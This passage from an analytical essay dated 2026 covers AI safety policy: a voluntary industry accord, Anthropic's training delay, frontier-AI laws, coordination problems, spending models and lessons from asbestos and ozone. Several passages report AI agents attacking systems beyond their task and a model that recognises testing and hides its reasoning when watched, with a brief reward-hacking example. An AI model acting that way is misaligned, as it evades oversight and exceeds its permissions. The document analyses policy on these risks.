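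Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, but Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended and did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The controls address the summer's incidents fairly directly, but they do nothing about the request in the July statement, because none of the four layers affects how fast anyone develops AI. The closest step to the international effort that the statement's signers had asked for was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

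### November and Anthropic's delay

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the Center's 2023 statement on extinction. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that signers of the new statement ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The offering still raised $81 billion, the most on record.

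Amodei answers this kind of criticism with what he calls the race to the top, in which a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts the best recruits and rivals copy its practices to compete for them. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The evaluation group METR had just found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself.

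The second essay, dated 30 November, contained the first announcement of a delay with specific dates. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

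The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, ran Anthropic's training delay through its model and found that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. This has a larger estimated effect because it recurs with each new model, while the training delay happens once. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up through the whole period of rapid automation, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require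 every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

Lifland's group favours a full pause, and its figures are medians of very wide distributions. The figures also measure only time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and plans to add more than a hundred, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If their work goes well, the benefit could be greater than that of a three-day delay alone. Still, if pacing is meant to hold back capabilities until safety catches up, two or three days is very little.

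Outsiders also have to take the delay on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. In its filing of 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, as a risk to its business, so the "not a safe AI company" statement cannot have caused it. The writer believes that the company did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that its products kept arriving on schedule. The evaluators might have helped to confirm the delay, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies are not giving them all the access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

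### What the law requires

Binding rules come mostly from American states and the European Union, and the states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

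These laws address the warnings about loss of control and about misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks. A company that publishes a poor framework and follows it has largely complied. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept another as its working policy. The fines are tiny compared with an $81 billion share sale. The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California, loss of control of a model counts when it causes death or bodily injury, and the July break-ins hurt nobody. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, may or may not have covered the break-ins.

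The EU's AI Act is broader, but European lawmakers have postponed a large part of it. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to decide on jobs, loans or benefits, will now start on 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, on 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce risks that include loss of control. Europe has therefore kept its rules on catastrophic risks while postponing most of those on unfair automated decisions, the kind of imbalance that critics of extinction warnings complain about. The European Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

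Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Warnings it answers | What it leaves alone |
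|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse, through disclosure | The pace of development; harm to individual users; unfair decisions |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same, with faster incident reports | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | The same, with an outside check on whether companies keep their promises | The same |
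| EU AI Act | Partly in force, high-risk duties postponed | Unfair decisions, sexual fakes, and catastrophic risks from the most capable models | The pace of development |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Bill | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse, through evaluations and a power to block models | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Bill | The same, with government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval at release comes after the internal testing in which the July break-ins happened |
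| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, one Republican backer | Loss of control, through evaluators inside companies and liability for models' unintended actions; also the pace of development | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

None of the seven is aimed at mass job loss, although most voters expect it. Little addresses concentration of power beyond the EU's bans on practices such as social scoring. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what happened in July and to doing what the July signers wanted, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But even if Congress passed it this month, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028, long after the six to twelve months Amodei gave for a swarm that could seize the internet. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only one that fully acts on the extinction warning.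 It would ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Why people who hear a warning do not act on it

Companies prefer to explain their failure to slow down by pointing to competition, which game theorists would describe as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather that all of them slowed down than that none did. But whatever its rivals do, each gains by continuing, since it wins customers, investors and researchers from those who stop, so they all continue. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because a new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone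 was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Since 2025, the company's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

The dilemma explains why the pauses were brief, but a company can show more restraint than it implies. Amodei says that Anthropic held one model back from February to June 2026 and gave up much of its lead, yet the company still went on to make the largest share offering in history. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of caution, but the announcement evidently did not scare them off. Companies do need the government's help to agree on limits with their rivals, because antitrust law makes such agreements difficult.

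Governments make the same argument, with more at stake. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said as he signed the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. An article in The New Indian Express compares this view with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's four inputs are the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. A belief that the winner takes everything reduces the room for agreement more than any other setting. When the leader would pause but the laggard would race ahead, the solution is for the laggard to come to fear catastrophe more. If that is right, warnings that reach Beijing matter more than chip controls.

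Xi Jinping warned in July that people must keep AI from escaping human control. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for both slowing down and holding China back, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described this as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

How much China limits an American slowdown depends on how long the slowdown has to be. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies trail American ones by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slowdown would leave them less to learn from, so American companies would keep much of their lead. Lifland accepts that there is some room to slow down but thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer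 than any lead, so a treaty is necessary. A treaty would need a way to check compliance, and past arms agreements suggest this would be hard. The 1963 test ban covered only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

A second obstacle is that responsibility for acting is spread over many people, which Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy list among decision-makers' errors. The July signers, who included the heads of the laboratories, asked the government to develop the tools for slowing down. The government responded in September with an accord stating that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies point to their rivals, companies and the government both point to China, and the states legislate because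 Congress has not. Each of them can truthfully say that acting alone would not be enough.

Another response has been to wait for better evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026, Amodei compared governments with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and recalled how hard it had been to persuade policymakers before they could see AI's effects for themselves. There is a good case for waiting, since slowing AI would also delay cures and wealth, and the harm may never come. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take both the danger and the case for waiting seriously, and recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. For instance, IFP, the think tank where they work, proposes that American and Chinese officials draft joint guidelines now and prepare the means to verify them,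 which would lay the groundwork for a slowdown without starting one yet.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about superintelligence for more than two decades, argued in 2017 that decisive evidence would never arrive. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People judge whether there is an emergency by looking at one another, and everyone is trying to look calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish leaving. He expected that evidence about AI would always be open to dispute and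 that nothing would serve as an alarm. He added that experts near a breakthrough often cannot see it coming, citing Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew.

Eight years later, in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predicted that people would explain away warning signs. People had already dismissed cases of AI models lying or trying to escape, they argued, because these were rare and happened in contrived tests, and would treat slightly better attempts as old news. A clear disaster would have to involve an AI too weak to kill everyone, so people would draw some other lesson from it, perhaps that they needed smarter AI quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares point to COVID-19, after which governments did not ban experiments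 that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause. They allowed that a small disaster could bring a strong response if people in government were already prepared to use it.

Events after July 2026 support half of Yudkowsky's argument. People did dispute the evidence of danger: some observers stressed that staff had switched off some of the models' guardrails, and the president spoke of a hoax. Officials also treated the incidents as mainly a lesson about hacking, which is why the accord has a clause on unintended break-ins and none on the pace of development. But people did not dismiss the incidents as old news. METR published an investigation of the OpenAI case, rival chief executives agreed in public that they were going too fast, and two of the companies interrupted training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he signed the July statement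 because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky had said nobody would be able to do.

The incident may not have been the only cause of the alarm, since the public had already turned against data centres. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes how that anger merged with worry about AI agents, after years in which much of the left had seen talk of AI risk as marketing. This looks like the exception Yudkowsky and Soares described, but the people who were ready were mostly outside government and had prepared for a different issue.

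The fire-alarm argument was right that the evidence would stay open to dispute, but probably wrong that this would keep people from saying publicly that AI development should stop. By mid-September, saying so was respectable. The analogy also leaves out the losses from stopping alone. Latané and Darley's subjects lost nothing by leaving the smoky room, whereas an AI company that stops alone gives up money and a government that stops alone fears giving up far more. Common knowledge of the danger makes it easier to agree to stop together, but someone still has to negotiate the agreement and check that the others have stopped.

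## How much attention would be enough

To say that a six-week delay, or $566 million a year from safety funders, is too little, we need some idea of what would be enough. People who argue about AI risk use at least three standards, often without naming them. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of reducing a risk with what people would pay to reduce it. The marginal test compares how much good the next dollar would do in different places. The precautionary principle is meant for dangers whose probability is disputed, and gives the most weight to whether the harm is reversible. The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same risk.

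### Pricing a 1% chance of death

Governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death, because they have to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. This price is called the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by looking at their choices, such as how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

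Suppose that AI gives each person a 1% chance of dying. At $10 million a life, removing the whole risk is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. If spending can remove only a tenth of the risk, that reduction is worth $10,000 a person. For 330 million Americans that comes to $3.3 trillion, or $330 billion a year for ten years, slightly over 1% of the economy. The country should spend no more than this on the reduction, and less if a cheaper measure would achieve the same thing.

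The sum is proportional to the risk. At 0.1% it is $33 billion a year. At 10%, which Hubinger gave as a minimum, it is $3.3 trillion a year. The estimate starts to become unreliable at that level, because few people could pay $100,000 however much they wanted to live. Economists measure the value of a statistical life from very small risks, and each further dollar is harder to give up as people have less income left.

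### Jones's answer

The Stanford economist Charles Jones allows for this in a model of the whole economy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. After a period of about ten years, extinction either happens or doesn't, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys only as much safety as the lost consumption is worth. That condition can be written as:

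s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones uses figures he considers low, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. On those figures, the country should spend a little under 2% of its income every year.

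The full version also assumes that spending has diminishing returns and that no amount of money can remove all of the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
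|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

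Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions together, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 550 times what safety funders gave in 2025. If AI companies also spend 3% of their investment on safety, which is only a guess, 1% of GDP is still more than 30 times what funders and companies spend together. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

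With the other baseline figures unchanged, the best level of spending in Jones's model falls from 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% to zero once the risk is below about 0.25%. The drop is this steep partly because the model assumes that the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the hundredth. If a few cheap measures work much better than the rest, a modest budget makes sense at much lower risks.

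Mitigation in this sense also includes more than research grants. Most of what the United States "spent" on COVID-19 was lost output, and by the same reasoning, output lost by slowing AI down would count towards the 1%.

### Shulman and Thornley's shopping list

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start with a list of measures a government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. The whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

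They judge that the list would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. That would save an average of 181,500 American lives. The benefit is worth $646 billion if each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and the total is steeply discounted because the benefit comes late. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

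None of this counts people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley consider that a strength. They argue that voters would stop supporting a government that asked them for heavy sacrifices on behalf of distant generations, whereas American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis routinely.

The weak point is the 0.1, a judgement they illustrate but do not derive. It matters less for AI than for the rest of the list, because safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. By their cautious method, that part is worth its cost if it cuts the decade's chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks the loss-of-control warnings are probably wrong could still accept that the spending is worthwhile.

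But $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, and safety funders already expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. AI safety funding is therefore close to the level this list implies, though still far below Jones's 1% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley presumably didn't mean the list as a ceiling, since they want governments to fund everything that passes the test. The case for spending a few billion dollars a year is strong on almost any assumptions, but the case for hundreds of billions depends on the size of the risk and on whether there is anything useful to buy.

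### Where the next dollar does most

A country has to rank the dangers it faces, because it can't run Jones's calculation separately for each one. If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war each justified spending 15.8% of GDP, nearly half the economy would go on preventing disasters, and people would value their remaining income far more than the calculation assumed.

Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money does most good, rank problems by scale (how much harm a solution would prevent), tractability (how much of the problem extra work would solve) and crowdedness (how much money and labour the problem already gets). Crowdedness matters because the first money usually buys the best measures. If one danger is ten times as bad as another but already gets twenty times the money, the next dollar spent on it does half as much good as a dollar spent on the other,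 other things being equal.

In Shulman and Thornley's example of diminishing returns, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

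For AI, this test gives a less alarming result than Jones's. Safety funding should more than triple between 2025 and 2026, so if returns fall in proportion, a dollar now does about a third of the good it did last year. Amodei argues that stronger models make better subjects for alignment research, so the problem may also have become easier to work on. Within the field, the test favours neglected topics such as control, which has nine conference papers compared with 657 on interpretability. But a topic may have few papers because nobody has good ideas for it, so a low count is only a reason to look closer. The test can show that a dollar would do more good in one place than another, but not whether the total is enough.

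David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disagrees with many effective altruists about the scale of the problem. They rank extinction first because it would wipe out an enormous future. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers a case in which every century carries the same risk of extinction and is worth the same. Halving this century's risk is then worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next one. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, a higher estimate of the risk lowers the value of halving it. Halving the risk has enormous value only if the danger is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad finds unlikely.

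AI might be the exception, if the danger lies mainly in a single transition to superintelligence. The objection barely affects Jones or Shulman and Thornley anyway, because they count people now alive, few of whom will see the next century. It matters more to those who count future people. So does Thorstad's (2024) *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which identifies three common errors that inflate the value of reducing the risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the corrections lower the result by only a few orders of magnitude, but that is a good answer only for someone who began with an astronomical number of future people.

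### When nobody agrees on the odds

Under the precautionary principle, if a harm could be serious and irreversible, people should not put off preventing it just because the science is uncertain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction. That is an ambitious claim, since lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

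The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, a government can't use uncertainty as an excuse to wait, but it could comply by taking fairly cheap steps, such as preparing the means to verify a slowdown. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the technology. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement that took this approach, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

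*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty to enact such a ban and acknowledges its drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the enforcement powers could help authoritarian rulers, though the drafters think the present course carries a greater risk of that. Almost everything governments have done falls short of this standard.

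Precaution still requires some judgment of probability, because without a threshold of plausibility it would forbid anything that someone could tell a frightening story about. It also gives no clear guidance when waiting could also do irreversible harm.

### Four objections

Jones's result depends on the size of the risk, which critics say nobody knows. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with car accidents, which insurers can count, and asteroid strikes, whose odds scientists can estimate from thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no such record or theory, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a government that limits people's freedom based on a number must be able to explain that number to them.

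Shulman and Thornley answer that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk is above some low value. That works for a few billion dollars of research but not for Jones's larger sums, where risks of 0.5% and 0.2% lead to opposite conclusions and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation is also stronger against burdensome restrictions, such as limits on who may release a model, than against research funding. Still, a government that refuses to estimate the risk and spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible.

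Many people with high estimates expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money would help with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Researchers have examples of systems learning the wrong goal, such as one rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes that learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks none comes close to supporting the stronger claim.

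Thorstad is right that a large step in the argument lacks support. His evidence that language models are different is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a chatbot's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what an agent does on a long task, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. The main limit of Thorstad's criticism is that it challenges an argument for a high risk without showing that the risk is low. If the argument fails to establish a 10% risk, the risk could still easily be 1%.

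Divided among the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counts in the field, $310 billion a year would be more than $280 million each. Even if the field is several times larger than that, nobody could sensibly spend such a budget on salaries. Jones's model accounts for this problem, since ineffective spending is one cause of the zeros in his results.

Computing power could absorb far more money than salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses half its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If it moves some of the customers' share to safety early, when the knowledge gained can reduce the risk for the rest of the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service.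 These results assume that safety research works as the model supposes, so they show only that computing could be a good use of money. The amount needed is easier to estimate for biology, because some of its defences need no new ideas. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of $18.4 billion to set up wastewater monitoring across the United States and $10.4 billion a year to run it.

**Safety work that speeds up AI.** Jones's formula assumes that spending can only lower the risk. But some safety work also improves the product, and the profits pay for the next model. Gan finds that a company loses little by fixing its safety budget before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the research also advances capabilities. Funders can avoid part of the problem by preferring work with less commercial use, such as outside testing and governance. Taking the computing power for safety work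 from capability research, instead of from customers, slows progress directly. In Gan's model, that gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to each model's dangers for longer, because its successor comes later.

**Losses from delay.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now stresses what people lose by waiting for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, ordinary ageing. Someone with 40 years left to live, who would get 400 if superintelligence cured ageing, could accept a 90% chance of dying at once without lowering their life expectancy. This calculation counts every year as equally valuable. Bostrom also models people who value later years less, and still finds that high risks are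 often worth taking for people now alive.

His conclusion is less hostile to caution than it sounds. For many settings of the model he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said that he had left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that deciding on the best timing overall would need other factors too. The gamble also looks better when the alternative is no progress at all. Jones had found earlier that people might accept large risks from an AI that cured disease. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which extends that work, finds that the case for accepting them weakens once people can pause for safety research or the economy can grow without advanced AI. In any case, the objection is to slowing AI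 down, and spending a billion dollars on research would not delay cures by much.

### Which risks fall short

Attention to the misuse of AI in biology falls short by all three standards, and the case for more would hold even if AI turned out to add little to the danger. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19 come roughly once a century, and that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the biological defences they propose would cost. The country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and, by their account, not much more since. More money could be spent usefully, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads.

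Loss of control also gets too little attention under all three tests, though this conclusion is less certain. Jones's model supports huge spending only if the risk over the next decade is more than a few tenths of 1% and money can reduce it. The marginal test still favours more work on loss of control because so much is at stake, though the advantage is shrinking as funding grows. The case is clearest under the precautionary test, because the harm would be permanent and no law yet limits the pace of development.

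Concentration of power fails two of the tests because a group that no longer has to answer to courts or voters would be hard to remove, and few funders work on preventing it. Cost-benefit analysis helps little here, since the value of a statistical life doesn't measure the harm of losing the vote.

The other five get too little attention by at most one standard. Cyberattacks get too little by cost-benefit analysis, because a company that releases a model bears little of the damage from its misuse and so will spend less on safeguards than they are worth to everyone else. But a large security industry already works on the problem, and victims can usually recover. Harm to individual users also gets too little by cost-benefit analysis if chatbots really cause deaths, because preventing even 100 a year would be worth up to $1 billion. Mass job loss, manipulation and unfair automated decisions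 kill few people directly and leave more time for correction, so the case for doing more about them depends on the marginal test. They get little of the safety funders' money, and an audit of one widely used hiring or benefits system could correct thousands of decisions.

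## How past warnings about other dangers turned out

A base rate, meaning how often comparable past warnings came true, would help in judging whether the AI warnings are true. If nine in ten past warnings of serious harm had come true, it would take strong reasons to doubt the next one. Nobody has such a figure, but the best-known collection of past warnings comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with environmental information.

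The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, has 14 case studies, among them asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The editors chose well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. In every case people had treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. The editors also tried to include false alarms by asking industry representatives for examples. Some recommended an American publication that listed about 25, but declined the editors' invitation to present the strongest half dozen. The Y2K bug, another possible false alarm, may have been a real danger that repairs prevented.

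Many contributors to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the ozone chapter. For the second volume (2013), the editors took advice on topics from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy whose founders included Irving Selikoff, one of the doctors who proved that asbestos causes cancer. That volume's part on health hazards has nine chapters on missed warnings, such as those about leaded petrol, and one on false alarms. Even if the histories are accurate, a collection of disasters can't show how often warnings come true.

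### Asbestos and the ozone layer

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and that its particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass, under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace what followed. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said the nine others from his workroom had all died. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more trouble to control the dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

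In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers who had spent 20 years or more in the asbestos industry. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years, and the rules did not protect the builders and fitters who used asbestos products. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that can follow a few months of exposure. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report.

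By then asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. Gee and Greenberg put the likely toll in Europe over the following decades at 250,000 to 400,000. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands would have spared about 34,000 people by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

Some of the delay had nothing to do with bad faith. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories usually became less dusty in the meantime, so a company could always say that the evidence came from old conditions and that the present ones were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". AI has a much faster version of this problem, because a company may release a new model before researchers understand the faults of the last one. But while evidence from dusty factories overstated the danger in cleaner ones, evidence from a weak model probably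 understates the danger from a stronger one.

The ozone warning had a much better outcome. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. By 1978 the United States had banned CFCs as aerosol propellants, and the European Community agreed on voluntary limits in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Farman and his colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol introduced international controls. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) reports that governments have since phased out more than 99% of the chemicals the protocol covers.

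The ozone hole of 2025 was one of the weakest in more than two decades, and at its peak the missing ozone weighed over 25% less than the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that American government scientists blamed unusually strong polar winds, and that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. The size of the hole in a single year is therefore weak evidence for or against the warning.

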